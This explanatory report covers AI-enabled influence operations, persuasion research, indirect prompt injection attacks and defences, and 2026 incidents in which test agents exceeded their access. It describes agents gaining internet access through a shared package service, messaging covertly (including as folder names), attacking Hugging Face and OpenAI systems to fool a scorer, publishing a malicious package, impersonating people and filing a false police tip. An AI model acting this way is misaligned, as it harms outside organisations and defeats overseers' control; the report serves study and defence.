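The most obvious change is the volume of false content. A lone operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube months ahead. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences,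 which would have doubled the work for a human newsroom.

An AI agent can also keep a fake persona consistent. A fake local journalist, for example, has to hold the same opinions and write in the same style for months, even when the staff running the account change. An agent can do this by rereading a file of instructions at the start of every session. An operation that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates used one such file across hundreds of sessions and ran about 300 fake influencer accounts.

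Of these changes, replying in real time is the least familiar. Operators linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran, who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. A human impersonator could do this too, but would need to know the activist's style well and could keep up only a few conversations at once.

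Anthropic rated the reach of most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A rating of one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform. The table lists six of these operations.

| Operation | What Claude helped to automate | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Political marketing in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts made to look like public opinion | 1 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 invented news sites | 2 |
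| Turkish company targeting Malaysian voters | A system for running about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Operators linked to the MEK | Live chats in a real activist's name | 2 |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | Invented news stories for scheduled videos | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a radio station | 4 |

Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The Russian operation did best because it already had a radio station and could get its material onto the national broadcaster. The low ratings are only partly reassuring, because Anthropic stopped several of the operations before they could build an audience and cannot directly observe what happens to content after it leaves Claude.

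Access to accounts mattered more in some cases than in others. The Kenyan operator received finished posts with a button for copying them all, so Claude wrote the posts and a person or other software published them. The live impersonation depended on a connection to Telegram, because pasting messages by hand would be slow with dozens of contacts.

### From fake accounts to swarms

In the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe AI swarms as a threat that might come next. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared aim across platforms. The agents vary what they say, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. If an opinion seems to come from hundreds of unconnected people, others may adopt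 it because they think it is normal, even if no single post persuades them.

Several parts of this description match operations that Anthropic has observed. Agents have kept persistent memory files, imitated real people and talked to targets live, and operators have managed about a thousand fake accounts from one system. However, people set the political line in those operations, and in the MEK case a committee approved the content. Anthropic did not describe a large group of agents that worked out its own strategy from its audience's reactions.

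The claims about effects are forecasts. Nobody has shown that a swarm of this kind has changed an election or shifted what a population believes to be normal. The forecasts follow fairly directly from abilities that agents already have, and cheaper models make large numbers of agents more affordable. It is still uncertain whether platforms would notice the coordination and whether real users would pay attention.

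### Does personal data make persuasion stronger?

The MEK-linked operators also built psychological profiles from almost 52,000 archived messages. They evidently expected personal data to make their messages more effective, and two experiments have tested a version of that idea.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes each. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have it, which is equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 64%. Without the information,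 GPT-4's advantage over the human was smaller and not statistically significant, and human opponents did not measurably benefit from having it.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) was a far larger study, covering 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. Personalising the conversation increased the shift by an average of 0.43 points, while the most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points in total.

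The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Its confidence interval runs from 26% to 161%, so the true effect could be modest. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, and only about 150 people debated each version. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison with many more people.

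Their models also had less to gain from a file about the user, because they were already trying hard to persuade and participants could reveal their concerns during the conversation. Salvi's debates followed a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion, which gave the model fewer chances to learn what mattered to the other person. The studies also differed in countries, issues and scales, so one result can't be converted into the other.

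The larger study is better evidence that basic personal data does little to make a conversation more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found much bigger gains in persuasiveness from training models to persuade (up to 51%) and from instructing them to use many facts (up to 27%). The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, nearly 30% of the factual claims were wrong.

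Neither experiment gave a model years of someone's private messages or let it pose as a friend. Personal data could also help before any argument begins, by showing whom to contact and what would get them to reply. The wholesaler's inbox helped the fraudster mostly in this way.

### Is attention the real limit?

Both experiments paid people to take part, so the models' output never had to compete for attention. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) consider getting attention the main obstacle. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argue that the web already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that people mostly consume it because it suits what they already believe. On this view, producing more misinformation would change little, and improving its quality wouldn't help much either, since crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe them.

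Data on exposure support the argument. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) found that 1% of the users studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. The weak engagement in Anthropic's cases is also consistent with the argument. One Russian state-media post that Claude had helped write drew about 2,000 views on Telegram.

Later work has tested parts of the argument. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it began using AI. Its daily output more than doubled, and its articles remained about as persuasive. This shows that AI can increase supply without lowering quality, but not that the site found more readers. Schroeder and colleagues reply more directly that swarms could create an appearance of popularity and so affect what people choose to read, though this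 is still a forecast. In *Don't panic (yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay still found little evidence that generative AI had affected elections much.

People have limited attention, so another 70 fake news sites probably won't change many minds. This limit matters less when propagandists can get their stories into outlets that already have readers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation.

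A false page can also reach people through a chatbot's answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is already waiting for the reply, so the page doesn't need to attract readers of its own. This makes data voids more valuable to propagandists than their small number of visitors would suggest.

### A false tip to the police

False information can do harm even if it reaches only one reader. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, though nobody had told it to file a false report. Fortune reported the incident that October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed that month, after reviewing its tests and its own use of Claude.

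The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". A chatbot without web access that invented the same story would have misled one user at most, unless that user passed it on. This model had access to a web form, so it could send the story directly to investigators, who may have to spend time on a tip before dismissing it.

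## How outsiders take over AI agents

A web page can contain instructions as well as false claims. An outsider can use such instructions to take over an agent's access without breaking into any computer, as with the hidden instructions in the bookkeeping agent's invoice. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model. Greshake and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), planting instructions in material that a language model would later retrieve. Some of these instructions sabotaged the results of an AI search engine.

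Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden request to forward the last month of internal messages. The recipient asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The agent reads the hidden request and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to pick a victim.

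### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness sends the model text that mixes the developer's rules and the user's request with whatever the tools have returned. The harness can label these parts, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than a sentence on a web page. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will respect the labels, and nothing outside the model enforces them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

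Ordinary software can send commands and data separately. If someone types a database command into the "name" box of a well-built web form, the database stores it as a name instead of running it. Language models have no separate channel for data.

Developers can't solve the problem by training a model to ignore every instruction in a document, either, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. A bookkeeper might tell an assistant to do whatever the accountant asks in her latest email, and a programmer might tell a coding agent to follow an installation guide. The model has to judge whether an instruction is legitimate based on what the user wanted, and an attacker can try to fool it.

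### Why harm depends on combined access

An attacker who takes over an agent gains only the access that the agent already has. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can search the whole inbox, read new mail from anyone and send messages. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to find customers' bank details and send them to an outside address. When the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email and, if it obeys the instructions, sends out the bank details.

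If the assistant can read new mail but not the archive, it has no bank details to send to the stranger. It may still obey the stranger's instructions to send email in the firm's name, perhaps with a false invoice attached.

If the assistant can search the archive but reads only mail from colleagues, the attacker's email won't reach the model unless a colleague forwards it or the attacker gets into a colleague's account. Messages from other agents can also carry hostile instructions.

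Finally, suppose the assistant reads everything but cannot contact anyone outside the firm. It might copy the bank details into its summary, but only the bookkeeper would see them. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by getting the assistant to write that the timber merchant has a new bank account. The bookkeeper might then pay the attacker by hand.

Each kind of access therefore adds little to the risk of data theft unless the agent also has the other two. Other harms require fewer kinds of access, so an agent that can read mail from strangers and delete files could destroy a firm's records without sending any data out.

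Blocking every way an agent could send data out is also harder than it sounds, because opening a link or loading an image sends a request to another computer, and that request can contain stolen data. Willison also describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A poisoned web page led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browser. A programmer would want a coding agent to have all of that access for ordinary work.

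### Jailbreaks and stolen passwords

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its rules. The spies were jailbreaking Claude when they told it that they were a security firm running defensive tests. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim of someone else's attack. A developer can ban an account that keeps attempting jailbreaks, but banning the victim of an injection would not stop the attacker.

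OpenAI tests its models against both indirect injections and direct ones, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of the direct attacks and 97.13% of the indirect ones. The two sets of attacks may not be equally difficult.

In ordinary credential theft, which doesn't need a model, a thief logs in with the bookkeeper's password and reads the mail. The firm can shut the thief out by changing the password. An attacker who uses injection doesn't need the password, because the assistant is already logged in. Changing the password would leave the malicious email in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again when it next summarizes the mail. The two methods can be combined, as in the Antigravity demonstration, which used injection to steal credentials.

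### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In 2025 the firm Aim Security found a flaw, EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract some of that material by sending an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the attack combined untrusted email, Copilot's access to company data, and an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. These are the three parts of Willison's trifecta.

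*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Copilot that required no click from the victim, and calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection against an AI product in use. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, also let a malicious email gather data from a user's inbox, but the data left only if the user clicked a link, so a cautious employee could still stop the theft.

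Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The flaw made an attack possible, but Microsoft fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers. Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

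### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. An AI tool played a part, but the attack may not have involved prompt injection. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies involvement.

According to Binance's preliminary account, reported in Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), an employee downloaded an AI coding tool in June that someone had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' cryptocurrency. In September they lured another engineer into a fake job interview and got malicious code onto that engineer's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control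 of two wallet developers' machines. They stole the money nine days later. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) puts the amount since frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), but it has not said that they compromised the tool by prompt injection. They may instead have used it from the engineer's computer with the engineer's permissions, which would be closer to credential theft.

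UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element. In his view, none of the other steps, including the tampered software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions, needed a language model.

If Segal is right, the tool helped with one step, the move from one engineer's computer to two others. Attackers made such moves long before companies had AI tools, so the thieves might have succeeded without this one. The $6.3 billion is the cost of the whole operation, and nobody has shown how much of it was due to the tool. Still, when a company gives an internal agent broad access, any intruder who gains control of the agent gets that access too.

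### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

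The company also turns strong attacks from its contests into a benchmark, whose scenarios include stealing data, deleting it and making unauthorised payments. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. OpenAI reported 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's comparison did not include Astra, and attackers' success rates against most of the other companies' models in it were between 24% and 53%.

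The two companies used slightly different attacks and different safeguards, so small gaps between their figures mean little. The scores also depend on how new the attacks are. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%. By September, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the results it reports, and the same model's rate was 4.8%.

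A fixed benchmark replays known attacks, but a determined attacker changes tactics after each failure, so Anthropic also reports tests with an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. The table shows this attacker's results against Fable 5.1 and the results of a browser test that reused attacks developed against an older Claude model. The safeguards are filters that look for injected instructions. The browser test also includes a check that can block dangerous actions.

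| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

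The safeguards stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have worked. But the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers seldom know the exact set-up, and they risk detection each time they try.

A safeguard against malicious users may have made these coding results worse. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible misuse for hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, which included every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a successful attack. But the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted all of them on its own.

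A security test in which no attack succeeds shows only that the agent resisted the attacks in that test. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode, a setting in which Claude Code checks its own actions instead of asking the user. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack designed for that product, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

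### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still make eventual success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that they all fail.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
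|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, which isn't quite true of real attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100, which is much too high.

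The formula's estimate is probably too high because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts at the hard ones add few successes. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

If an attacker sends an email to many people, 1,000 agents read it, and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying its instructions, the average is one victim, whether or not the results are independent. But many of those agents may run the same model in the same harness, so an email that works on one will probably work on many others. The attacker might then get no victims from most emails and hundreds from one.

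Attackers can also practise before attacking an agent. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its own models. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A criminal could similarly practise on a mass-market assistant by buying a subscription. A company's private agent is harder to copy, so Anthropic's point about attackers not knowing the set-up applies better to private agents.

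### Restricting combinations of access

Some developers assume that an injection will eventually succeed, so they limit what the attacker can do with it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent any two of three capabilities in one session: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If the agent needs all three, a person should supervise it, for example by approving its actions.

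Meta's third property includes changes such as deleting a file, so the rule covers more than data theft. But it still allows an agent with no private data to read strangers' messages and act on them, so an attacker could make it post abuse or place false orders. The rule also restricts some agents more than others. A research assistant that reads the web may work well without private data, but the bookkeeper's assistant needs all three properties to answer customers. The bookkeeper would therefore have to approve its messages, and might stop reading them carefully after approving dozens.

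CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates instructions from data more strictly. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an assistant to pay the timber merchant's latest invoice. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the details, but it has no tools. Hidden text in the invoice therefore cannot add a step to the program.

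The text could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's account number. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against rules before any tool runs. One rule might allow payments only to accounts the firm has already approved.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) measured how this protection affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence.

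CaMeL works poorly for some tasks. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email requests, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. CaMeL also can't stop a malicious document from producing a false summary, and its guarantee depends on somebody writing good rules for each tool.

Filters are easier to add to an existing agent. VentureBeat reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for injected text with a check on the agent's behaviour, cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. At the lower rate, an attacker who made about 40 attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

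### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the model itself to recognise injected instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing the user's task. When OpenAI recreated scenarios from an earlier public contest, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train newer models.

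On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. OpenAI found no loss of normal capabilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests after training GPT-5.6 in this way. These results suggest that training reduces an agent's usefulness less than CaMeL does, though OpenAI tested its own product and used different tasks.

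But training does not offer the same kind of protection. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 independent attempts, and a new type of attack might need far fewer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

When a model trained to resist injections falls for one anyway, the attacker can use everything the agent has access to, whereas restricting access limits the loss even if the model is completely fooled. If the bookkeeper's assistant can't send anything outside the firm, a stranger's emails can't make it send out the customers' bank details, however many times the stranger tries. Training is most useful when the job requires all three kinds of access, because the model's judgement may then be the only protection for the data.

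## When agents gain access nobody gave them

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage only if the agent can't get more access by itself. In 2026, several AI companies found that their agents could get far more access than anyone had intended.

The largest known case began in OpenAI's research environment in May and ended in July, after hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

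### A package service becomes a message board

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes. It intended most of them to work alone, and many had no internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package service that the company hosted. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, and all the agents shared a single copy of the service.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to reach the files through Artifactory. It failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. They could do this without breaking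 into anything because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write to Artifactory.

The table shows how their access grew from there. A cluster is a group of computers that software manages as one.

| Date in 2026 | Access the agents gained | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Messages to and from other agents | The shared Artifactory login |
| 26 May | The public internet | Artifactory's own connection |
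| 26 June | Administrator control of Artifactory | A previously unknown flaw |
| 8–9 July | A new message board, and the internet again | The rebuilt Artifactory |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | A public dataset |
| 11–12 July | Hugging Face's servers, then several of its clusters | Those credentials, unknown flaws, and more credentials found inside |
| 19 July | Administrator control of an OpenAI cluster | Known and unknown flaws, and keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory |

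OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. OpenAI then removed the shared login, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted its security tests on 7 July, but the people handling the outage didn't realise how important the message board was. By the next day agents had built another one, this time writing messages as folder names. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

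OpenAI's agents also met outside Artifactory. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that outside researchers later found roughly 18,000 messages that the agents had posted on an obscure German wiki since May.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. To pass, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

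Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and others ran an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never planned to release. About 1,200 agents used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

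Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the software. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some tried to disguise what they had done. They searched for Hugging Face credentials because records of other ExploitGym runs stored there might show how the scorer worked.

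On 10 July an agent found the 14 credentials and posted them on the board. The next day agents used them and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours after first getting in, they had administrator-level access across several clusters. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. One agent changed a private copy of Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached the working product.

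About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues found that once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. This figure doesn't show how likely OpenAI's agents in general are to attack a company, because most of the tens of thousands never used the board, and those that found it were usually stuck on an impossible task and already looking for a way to cheat.

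The agents had also misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it on the first evening, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI and the outside investigators give somewhat different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, since many had already decided that their tasks had no solution. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

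Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report. The three investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their broad totals are probably sound, but figures that depend on judging what an agent was trying to do are less certain.

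### OpenAI's own systems

Meanwhile, agents were also attacking OpenAI. From 9 July, agents in one test run tried to get their own software onto the machine they were supposed to break into by substituting it for a trusted copy in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in the research environment and reached login tokens for OpenAI's cloud systems, including the service that stores its secrets. Some of these agents, which ran on a different internal model, found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to make themselves administrators again.

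This activity finally set off the alert that led to the investigation. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in on 20 July and said publicly the next day that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI says the attack on its own infrastructure played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check this, because the METR and Redwood investigation covered only events up to 13 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by CBS News, considers the takeover "probably the most alarming event in this whole episode", partly because no independent investigator has publicly examined it.

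### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes four patterns of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. The agents cheated to earn a reward (reward hacking), kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

The impossible tasks were an important trigger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had received tasks in which the specified weakness could not be used to break in. Some of the earlier tasks were impossible for a simpler reason. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher said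 at the Black Hat security conference that, for one of them, the team "accidentally forgot to upload the file" that the agent needed.

Training had also rewarded agents for going around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social network, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

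That model had also trained while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI deleted the old messages when it rebuilt the service in July, but it was still testing a model that had learned in an environment where such workarounds helped. This may help explain why agents replaced the board so quickly.

The agents also influenced one another. One noted that the user had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. SC Media quotes another agent as reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents refused to take part, including one that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and another that posted its refusal.

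The harness and instructions also affected how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI later found that with the ones it uses in ChatGPT, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was in the research set-up. OpenAI also runs automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them during the tests in which the agents got into Hugging Face. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

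### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox.

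The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what they took their surroundings to be.

| Agents | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on the message board | Hugging Face was a real company and outside their task | Most joined the attack, and some refused |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real, though in two of four runs it decided that the target must belong to the exercise | Continued |
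| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
| An unreleased Claude model | The target was simulated, and later that it was real | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional company in its exercise had the same name as a real website. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real customer or business records. The unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

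Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

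The newest of the three models was the only one that stopped. Anthropic considers this a hopeful sign but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents. The models' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why they acted. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport cites research showing that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Their actions are better evidence, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four runs after writing that the company was real.

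In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it revised that view in September, when it disclosed a fourth. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four happened in tests from the same outside partner. In its new assessment, Anthropic faulted the models themselves for recklessness in pursuit of a task and for biased reasoning, a tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that the internet was real. That tendency makes their false belief that it wasn't real a weaker excuse.

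Meta and Google had similar incidents, in which models entered real companies' systems because a misconfigured test had left the models online. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that Meta learned of its incident from a testing partner. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, but the model went beyond what the testers had approved. Fortune (2026) reports that agents created fake profiles and attacked service providers. In one case, according to Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, an agent used invented accounts and impersonated real people to persuade someone to approve what it was doing. Internet access let it reach people whose cooperation it needed.

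Anthropic's October disclosure covered smaller incidents. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several besides the false tip to the Philadelphia police:

- When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculation anyway.
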